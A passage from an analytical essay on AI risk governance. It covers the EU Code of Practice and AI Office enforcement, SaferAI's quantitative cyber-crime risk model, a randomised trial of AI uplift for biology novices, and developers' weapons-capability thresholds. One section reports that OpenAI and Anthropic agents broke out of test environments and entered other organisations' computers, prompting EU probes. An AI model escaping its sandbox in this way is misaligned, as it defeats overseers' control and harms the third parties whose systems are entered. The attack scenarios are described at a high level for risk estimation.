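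Defenders of the flexible wording can point to proportionality, since the Code calls for more scrutiny where the risk is greater. A fixed quota of ten scenarios, for example, might lead every company to write ten careless ones. The Code also defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Since the developer must build its risk model on the scenarios, one too vague to support a risk model arguably fails that definition.

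The state-of-the-art requirement should also help, because it obliges developers to go beyond what most of their competitors do. It would help more if experts agreed on what the state of the art was, but Ziosi and colleagues found a lack of consensus, which leaves a developer room to defend quite different methods.

That leaves review by the AI Office, which I think is the best of these answers — 

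at least on paper. The Office receives the report without redactions (unless national security law requires them), including the results of the risk modelling and random samples from the evaluations. It is also the only body that can compare the scenarios of all the signatories, and if one company had left out an attack that five others considered plausible, it could ask why. The Code even contains a model of the precision it could demand. In the rules on protecting a model from theft, the drafters describe the outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own infrastructure.

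The public sees much less, because companies must publish summaries of their reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries need only describe the results and protections at a high level. Zhang found that companies rarely describe the expected attacker in public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or an easy scenario.

### The taskforce

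In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. At its third meeting, in March, the group discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Manipulation is harder to put into a scenario than a cyber attack that locks a hospital's records, because voters change their minds for many reasons and it is hard to tell whether manipulation was one of them. A useful scenario has to specify who is trying to persuade whom, of what, and how anyone would notice the effect.

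Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The members also considered combining these estimates into an industry-wide forecast. This could correct one company's optimism, but an average can mislead. If three companies expect to reach a tier in 6, 12 and 24 months, the average is 14 months, but the first such model would arrive in 6.

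In July the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to release a model because a competitor may already have released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A broad clause would undo much of Measure 4.2, since a developer could find a risk unacceptable and release the model anyway.

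### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their market access, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their special duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

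By early October the EU had sent more than 30 requests on subjects from copyright to safety. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports that the Office has around 125 staff. It quotes Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, who doubts that this is nearly enough. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export controls, and a regulator that cannot run a model has to rely heavily on the developer's account of it.

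The hardest cases so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments during the summer and entered other organisations' computers. Developers must consider such incidents when they next identify risks and write scenarios, even though these were not misuse. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted her staff had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

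It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they take effect if the model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree. The question also matters for scenarios, because the Code's signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, and the Commission may be unable to enforce much of that promise before release.

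In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was studying the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

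## Nine cyber attack scenarios turned into risk estimates

The European Code accepts risk estimates in either grades or numbers. Numbers are harder, but in December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried them for cyber crime with co-authors from universities and security companies. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wrote nine attack scenarios and estimated the annual damage from each in dollars, with and without useful AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend it for all four risks the Code specifies, but don't claim it works for slow, diffuse harms such as job losses.

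### Choosing the nine

The researchers described each attack by its actor, target and type. They rated actors on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the top cyber units of leading states (OC5). They sorted targets into four groups, such as critical infrastructure and organisations with money or valuable data. They started with seven types of attack from a study of real incidents. This gave 140 combinations, and some categories covered only part of an attack (phishing, for instance, is usually just the way in), so the researchers worked out fuller descriptions with security experts.

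They then applied four filters. They favoured attacks that were historically common, such as ransomware against companies. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, and scenarios that nearly duplicated others.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Amateur with up to $1,000 (OC1) | Smaller companies and regional banks | Changes the bank details on a real invoice |
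| Data theft | One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Clinics, law firms, schools | Buys stolen passwords, copies files and threatens to publish them |
| Access broker | One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Small and medium-sized companies | Steals passwords by phishing and sells them to other criminals |
| Denial of service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million (OC3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Floods servers with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
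| Ransomware, small company | About ten people with $1 million (OC3) | Company with 75 to 250 employees | Enters through a software flaw, then copies and encrypts files |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten people with $1 million (OC3) | Company with hundreds to a few thousand employees | The same |
| Small infrastructure | Leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | Electricity utility with 500,000 customers | Cuts power to tens of thousands of customers |
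| Large infrastructure | Leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | Utility with 7 to 9 million customers | Cuts power to about 1 million customers |
| Espionage | Top cyber unit of a leading state (OC5) | Maker of missiles and aircraft | Steals designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The ransomware and infrastructure scenarios come in pairs because the researchers wanted to see whether AI would let the same attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims.

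### The formula

For every scenario, the researchers multiply four quantities:

**expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success**

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attacks, 20 successes and $10 million of harm a year. A new AI model then attracts 20 more groups and lets each group attack 15 companies a year. The success rate rises to 3 percent, and the damage per success rises to $600,000 because the attackers find more valuable files. The 120 groups now make 1,800 attacks, of which 54 succeed, and the harm rises to $32.4 million, 3.24 times as much, even though none of the four inputs rose by more than half.

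Criminals don't publish these figures, so Murray and colleagues used police reports, company surveys and past cases to build a baseline, an estimate for a world without useful AI. For ransomware against small companies, they began with about 700 "affiliates", people or groups who rent ransomware from its makers and carry out the attacks. They assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten, that 40 percent of the teams targeted small companies, that 40 percent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of the remainder got in through a software flaw. This left about 10 groups.

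Three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year per group, and the researchers settled on 200. They estimated the damage from a successful attack at $650,000 for recovery plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the majority of victims who don't pay. With a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt, the total across all groups comes to about $102 million a year. Much of this is guesswork from patchy data, and the researchers' range for the number of groups runs from 1 to 40.

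### Dividing the attack into steps

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving through it. They generally kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. A ransomware attack on a small company needs 11 of the 14.

They treated the two preparatory tactics as certain to succeed. They gave the attackers a 60 percent chance of breaking in, 50 percent of running their code once inside, 70 percent of gaining administrator rights and 65 percent of reaching other machines. The other five tactics each have a chance of roughly 80 to 90 percent. Each figure assumes the earlier tactics succeeded, so multiplying them gives the 6.4 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. If AI raised the chances of the four hardest tactics by ten percentage points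 each, that would rise to 11.8 percent, almost double.

The researchers connected these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which each quantity depends on the ones that point to it. The arrows start at an AI model's test scores. When the user enters a higher score, the network updates the chances of the individual steps, the number of actors and the damage, then recalculates the total. A step can also include alternative methods. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with a 30 and a 40 percent chance of success, and needs only one to work, the combined chance is 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 58 percent. If the attacker needs both to work, it is 12 percent.

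These estimates assume that each step of an attack either works or fails, which doesn't fit partial success well. For example, thieves who copy half the files before somebody disconnects them may still collect a ransom.

### From test scores to crime

The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers measure an AI model's ability by the hardest task it can solve and assume it can solve all the easier ones.

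Real models don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best model the researchers knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those.

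No data connect such scores to crime, so the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. The team approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Small-company ransomware alone required 50 sets of estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability.

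In the discussion between rounds, the experts disagreed about whether AI would add many new ransomware groups. Some thought it would not, because the main obstacle is getting other criminals to accept you (LockBit, a large ransomware operation, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin). Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining anybody. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, and the researchers linked negotiation to Cybench partly because Cybench includes encryption tasks.

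Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values. In the small-company ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6 percent on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent.

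### What the estimates showed

The final step, Monte Carlo sampling, carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because each round uses only one expert's ranges, a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied with each other and not mixed with other experts' lower ones.

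With AI at the level of October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the phishing scenario, where the simulated experts pointed out that AI could already research victims and write personalized emails. But the researchers had removed scenarios in which they expected little uplift, so we can't infer from this result what share of all cyber crime AI makes worse.

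The estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. I would not conclude from these two results that AI protects large companies.

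The paper gives detailed figures from the simulated experts for small-company ransomware. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Quantity | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15.1%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 17.6%) |
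| Total yearly harm | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million in the table is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the table shows the most common result among many draws from lopsided distributions. The similar dollar figures therefore do not mean that AI left the harm unchanged, and the 1.6 percent chance of success does not mean that AI made the attackers worse. The table's two columns are comparable with each other, and the most likely harm nearly doubles between them.

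The ranges are very wide. With 2025 AI, the top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large, although a few very high estimates pulled up the human average. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

Comparisons between scenarios are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because some errors cancel out. If there are really 20 ransomware groups instead of 10, the harm doubles both with and without AI, so the ratio between them stays the same. To see what drives that ratio, the researchers compared the logarithms of the increases in the four quantities. In the invented example, this assigns about 34 percent of the increase each to attempts and the success rate, and about 16 percent each to the number of groups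 and the damage. In the real scenarios, the quantity with the largest influence varied, but it was never attempts. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would also attract more police attention.

The paired scenarios showed no clear sign that AI shifts ransomware groups towards larger companies. The infrastructure scenarios showed some sign of a shift towards larger targets, at least in the number of attackers.

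### Rare and unprecedented attacks

Choosing scenarios by historical prevalence makes sense for ordinary crime, since common attacks leave data, but it tends to exclude extreme but plausible scenarios, many of which have no precedent. Prevalence was only a preference here, and the researchers still included the large blackout. That scenario has never happened as a whole, so they sensibly supported it with precedents for its separate parts, including a flaw in a widely used remote-access product and malware from a 2022 attack in Ukraine.

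The formula has trouble with such attacks too. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

Rarity alone is no reason to leave a scenario out. An attack that has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cause $100 billion of harm has an expected cost of $100 million a year, almost exactly the baseline for small-company ransomware. Yet the chance that it would have happened in the past 50 years is only about 5 percent, so a search of the historical record would probably find no case. If AI tripled the yearly chance, the expected cost would rise by $200 million a year, and there would probably still be no case on record.

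Despite the equal averages, ransomware costs something every year, which companies can budget for, while the rare attack costs nothing in nearly every year and then $100 billion at once. The ranges in the study don't show this difference because they describe the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly harm. The $1.7 billion at the 95th percentile is therefore a high estimate of that average, not the harm to expect in one year out of twenty. A bank stress test checks whether the bank would survive the bad year, whatever the average year looks like.

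The researchers suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance centre GovAI, reports estimates of such a probability for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. In its 2025 pilot survey, security experts and forecasters considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods of breaking in. Their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

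None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is a worm attack. In a forum post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI said it believed the nine represented "the biggest risk quantity". The GovAI survey gives some reason to doubt that, although the survey was small and its results depend on AI reaching the assumed ability.

### Should anyone publish numbers this uncertain?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The data are weak, and the estimates assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities and leave out most of defenders' responses. Both choices raise the estimates. In the invented example, if safeguards kept half the attackers from using the model, the harm would be $21.2 million instead of $32.4 million. A developer deciding on a release would need to include the effect of safeguards.

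Their case for publishing anyway is that numbers show where people disagree. Two experts can both call a risk "significant" and only discover, when they have to write down a number of criminal groups, that one means 12 and the other 60. Numbers also let a regulator set a limit on harm. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have nothing comparable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and all twelve got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. (This study also comes from SaferAI, so it is not independent support.)

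In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that real outcomes can show an estimate to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase occurs, the model needs revising. This argument is less convincing for cyber crime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. If cyber crime costs about $500 billion a year, a tenfold rise in a $100 million scenario would add less than 0.2 percent to the total.

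Records of individual attacks may be a better check. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used the same MITRE categories to classify a year of real attacks that Anthropic had investigated. Their findings cast doubt on the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are, which matters for scenarios that rank attackers from OC1 to OC5.

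The alternative is to set a capability threshold without estimating a probability. Testers can observe whether a model does a dangerous task without guessing how many criminals exist. A threshold also works for an attack without precedent, provided somebody has thought of it, and it leaves less room for convenient assumptions. With a risk estimate, a company that wanted to release a model could halve the estimated harm by assuming 5 ransomware groups instead of 10, and nobody could prove it wrong. Even an honest estimate may not show whether the harm is within a limit. If a regulator set the limit at $500 million a year, the range for small-company ransomware would include values above and below it.

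However, whoever sets a threshold still makes an unwritten judgement about probability. A company that requires stronger protections at 50 percent on a cyber test has decided that a model scoring 49 percent is safe enough without them. A risk model can help the company choose that number and explain the choice. I think this is the best current use for estimates like SaferAI's, with the threshold itself still triggering the protections. For rare catastrophes, it may be more honest to give broad bands of probability than a figure such as $103 million. Murray and colleagues describe one proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues in which each band covers whole orders of magnitude.

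### Scores from October 2025

The study's figures for 2025 probably understate what attackers could do with AI today, because much stronger models, including Anthropic's Mythos, have since appeared. The study based its "state of the art" level on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Cybench and OpenAI's o3 for BountyBench, because the public results did not yet include newer models. The researchers already suspected that this made the AI of the time look weaker than it was.

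The estimates for AI that solves the hardest tasks may better reflect current models, but checking this would require running both benchmarks on those models. These are also the highest estimates the network can produce, so two models that both solve the hardest tasks get the same estimate, even if one is far more capable. To distinguish between such models, the researchers would need harder tests and experts willing to answer another long round of questions about them.

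## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology

SaferAI's researchers had no data linking an AI model's test scores to crime, so they asked experts to estimate the link. Biosecurity researchers lacked similar data. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

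In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, the largest public randomised trial on the question. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop such models, paid part of the cost and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

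### The scenario and its harmless substitutes

The trial was based on a scenario in which someone with almost no laboratory experience tries to build a virus from its known genetic sequence, alone and without a teacher. Letting 153 beginners practise this on a dangerous virus would have been irresponsible, so Hong and colleagues chose substitute tasks that require similar skills. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants also had a warm-up task, handling tiny volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring RNA. The materials for each task were unrelated, so nobody could combine them into something harmful.

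Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, find the right materials in an inventory that also contained useless ones, and learn to operate the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They also simplified the DNA task and did not ask anyone to connect the steps into one project. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the substitute virus is also simpler to make than influenza. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask a friend for help, so it is hard to say whether the substitutes overstate or understate what a novice could do.

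### Who took part, and who got the AI

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology. All took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

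Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 sessions of four hours each. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. The organisers blocked AI tools on the other group's computers. Four of that group's 76 participants later admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Neither group was allowed to message other people or study the subject at home.

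Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers with no part in the assessment collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together.

Before the trial began, the researchers also registered their main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Otherwise, with five tasks and more than twenty intermediate steps to choose from, they could have found some comparison that looked impressive by chance. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the sessions ended but before they learned who had been in which group, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark.

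### Four completions against five

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, and five in the internet group.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

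The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting completions by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest on the cell task, where it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 percent with AI and 63 percent without, a significant difference. But the researchers tested several such outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this result deserves some caution.

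Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and personal skill. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all. If a project needed three such tasks in a row and the gains were independent, 1.42 would compound to almost 2.9. But their estimate for the actual core sequence, from the same model, was only 1.32, again with a wide range. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered.

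### Why so few completions leave so much open

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference.

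Only 6.6 percent of the internet group finished. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, it would raise that rate to about 12 percent, and the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17 percent, and the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four.

Two more completions would also have put the AI group ahead. For a significant result on the researchers' chosen test, it would have needed 13 completions against the internet group's five. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

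Organisers can gain statistical power more easily by measuring something that about half the participants manage. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. But finishing a step is a less direct measure of the danger than finishing the whole sequence.

### What the result supports

The trial detected no effect on the core sequence. The result is also evidence against a very large effect, at least for people and models like those in the trial. It surprised the specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result. Their median guesses were 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent.

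The trial doesn't show that AI has no effect. It would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three, so it is poor evidence against an effect that large, and most of the smaller measurements suggest a modest benefit.

The trial provides little support for the stronger claim that the extreme scenario is safe, because whether somebody releases a dangerous virus also depends on how many people try, what they already know, whether they can get materials, and whether anybody stops them. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues evidently regard such trials as relevant but far from decisive. They estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3 percent before they saw the trial's result and 0.2 percent afterwards, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their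 estimate. If a later trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, their median would rise to 0.7 percent.

Five beginners also completed the sequence in eight weeks using only the internet. That is a low rate, but it shows that some danger exists even without AI. A finding of "no uplift" means only that AI doesn't add to that danger.

### A computer-based study with a much larger effect

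*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the study of 57 novices mentioned earlier, appeared in the same month. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The 4.16-fold gain seems to be a ratio of odds, since 17 is only 3.4 times 5. According to Scale AI, whose research division ran the study, participants worked on ten tasks from eight sets of test questions, and some already had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts for them.

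The two studies differ in how they count errors, as well as in whether people worked on a computer or in a laboratory. A wrong answer in the computer-based study lost only one mark, whereas in the laboratory trial a person whose cells died had to start again, and failing any one core task meant failing the main outcome.

Users limit what the AI can do, even on written tests. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Beginners may not know what to ask, or which of two confidently worded answers to trust. On the one long-form virology task in the computer study, AI made no clear difference, with participants scoring 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. This task was probably the closest to planning real laboratory work, so the two studies disagree less than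 they appear to from their headline numbers.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people attributed the laboratory result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and heavier AI users did no better with the cells. Both findings fit that explanation.

But a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks points to another cause. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces and the right method. The trial's records credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the correct pieces, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, or 21 percent. That looked like a failure at the bench. Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces and then used the wrong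 ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. (Those 29 may also have been the more able participants.)

Much of the trouble thus came from wrong advice, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer make several of the same mistakes. Novices could still lack the manual skill to follow better advice. Only another trial would show how much the improved advice helps, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7 percent of the novices given AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030.

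### Skilled people, teams and longer projects

An average over 77 beginners can hide a large effect on one of them, and one person may be enough for an extreme scenario. If AI enabled one unusually gifted participant to finish but made no difference to the other 76, the completion rate would rise by 1.3 percentage points, which no trial of this size could distinguish from luck.

Trained scientists could gain more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents let experts try out far more designs. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five suspicious cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, all involving working scientists, though the company could not establish that any of them intended harm. According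 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic believes that older models such as Claude Opus 4, one of those in the trial, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but it no longer believes this of its newer models.

The trial also kept people from working together. If five novices with AI each worked alone and succeeded at the rate seen in the trial, the chance that at least one would complete all three core tasks is about 23 percent. If one person's success at a task counted for the whole group, the chance would be nearer 37 percent, assuming that success at each task was independent of the others. Team members would also share what the AI told them, so teams need their own trial.

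The AI group had got further through the steps when the trial ended. With a few more weeks, more people might have finished in that group than in the internet group, or the internet group might have caught up. AI saved people about six days on the work with cells, which matters a good deal in an eight-week trial but very little to someone with a year to spare.

Trials of experts would be harder to run because, as a co-author of the novice trial explains in a post for METR, experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release. The co-author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper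 tests predict anything. This would suit hosted models, but the results would come too late for open-weight ones.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 judgements

A developer with a release date has to base its decision on evidence that takes less time to gather than a laboratory trial's results. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. The laboratory trial is mainly relevant to CB-1, because none of its participants were experts.

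The evidence comes mostly from automated tests and written exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier example. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had an unprotected version of Claude. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial is quick enough to run before a release, but it is far smaller than Active Site's and measures planning, not practical skill. In February 2026, Anthropic listed virology tasks and a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" among its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, under an older set of thresholds. Zhang notes that even after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that this model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

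In June, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. On CB-1, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July.

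Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company changed its threshold for new weapons in August, so judgements made before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and kept the existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version.

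Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 could help people with basic training, and assumed that it could. It was also unsure whether the model could replace rare experts, but concluded that it could not. Applying the margin of safety that the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends would mean being cautious in both cases, and more so for the CB-2 threshold, where the harm could be greater and nobody has published a laboratory trial with experts. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions on Mythos 5.1 already provide some of that margin, but how much depends on how well the vetting and filters work, which uplift trials don't measure.

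## Cyber tests and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to make a judgement about hacking similar to the hardest ones Anthropic made that summer, which were about biology. It was preparing its model GPT-6 Astra, and could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the top danger level in its own rules. OpenAI had written those rules in April 2025, when it thought none of its models was capable enough to pose a severe risk in biology or cyber security.

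### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits routine testing of new models to dangers that meet five criteria. There must be an identifiable, plausible path from the AI to the harm. Testers must be able to measure the ability that the path requires. The harm must be severe. It must also be "net new", which means that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

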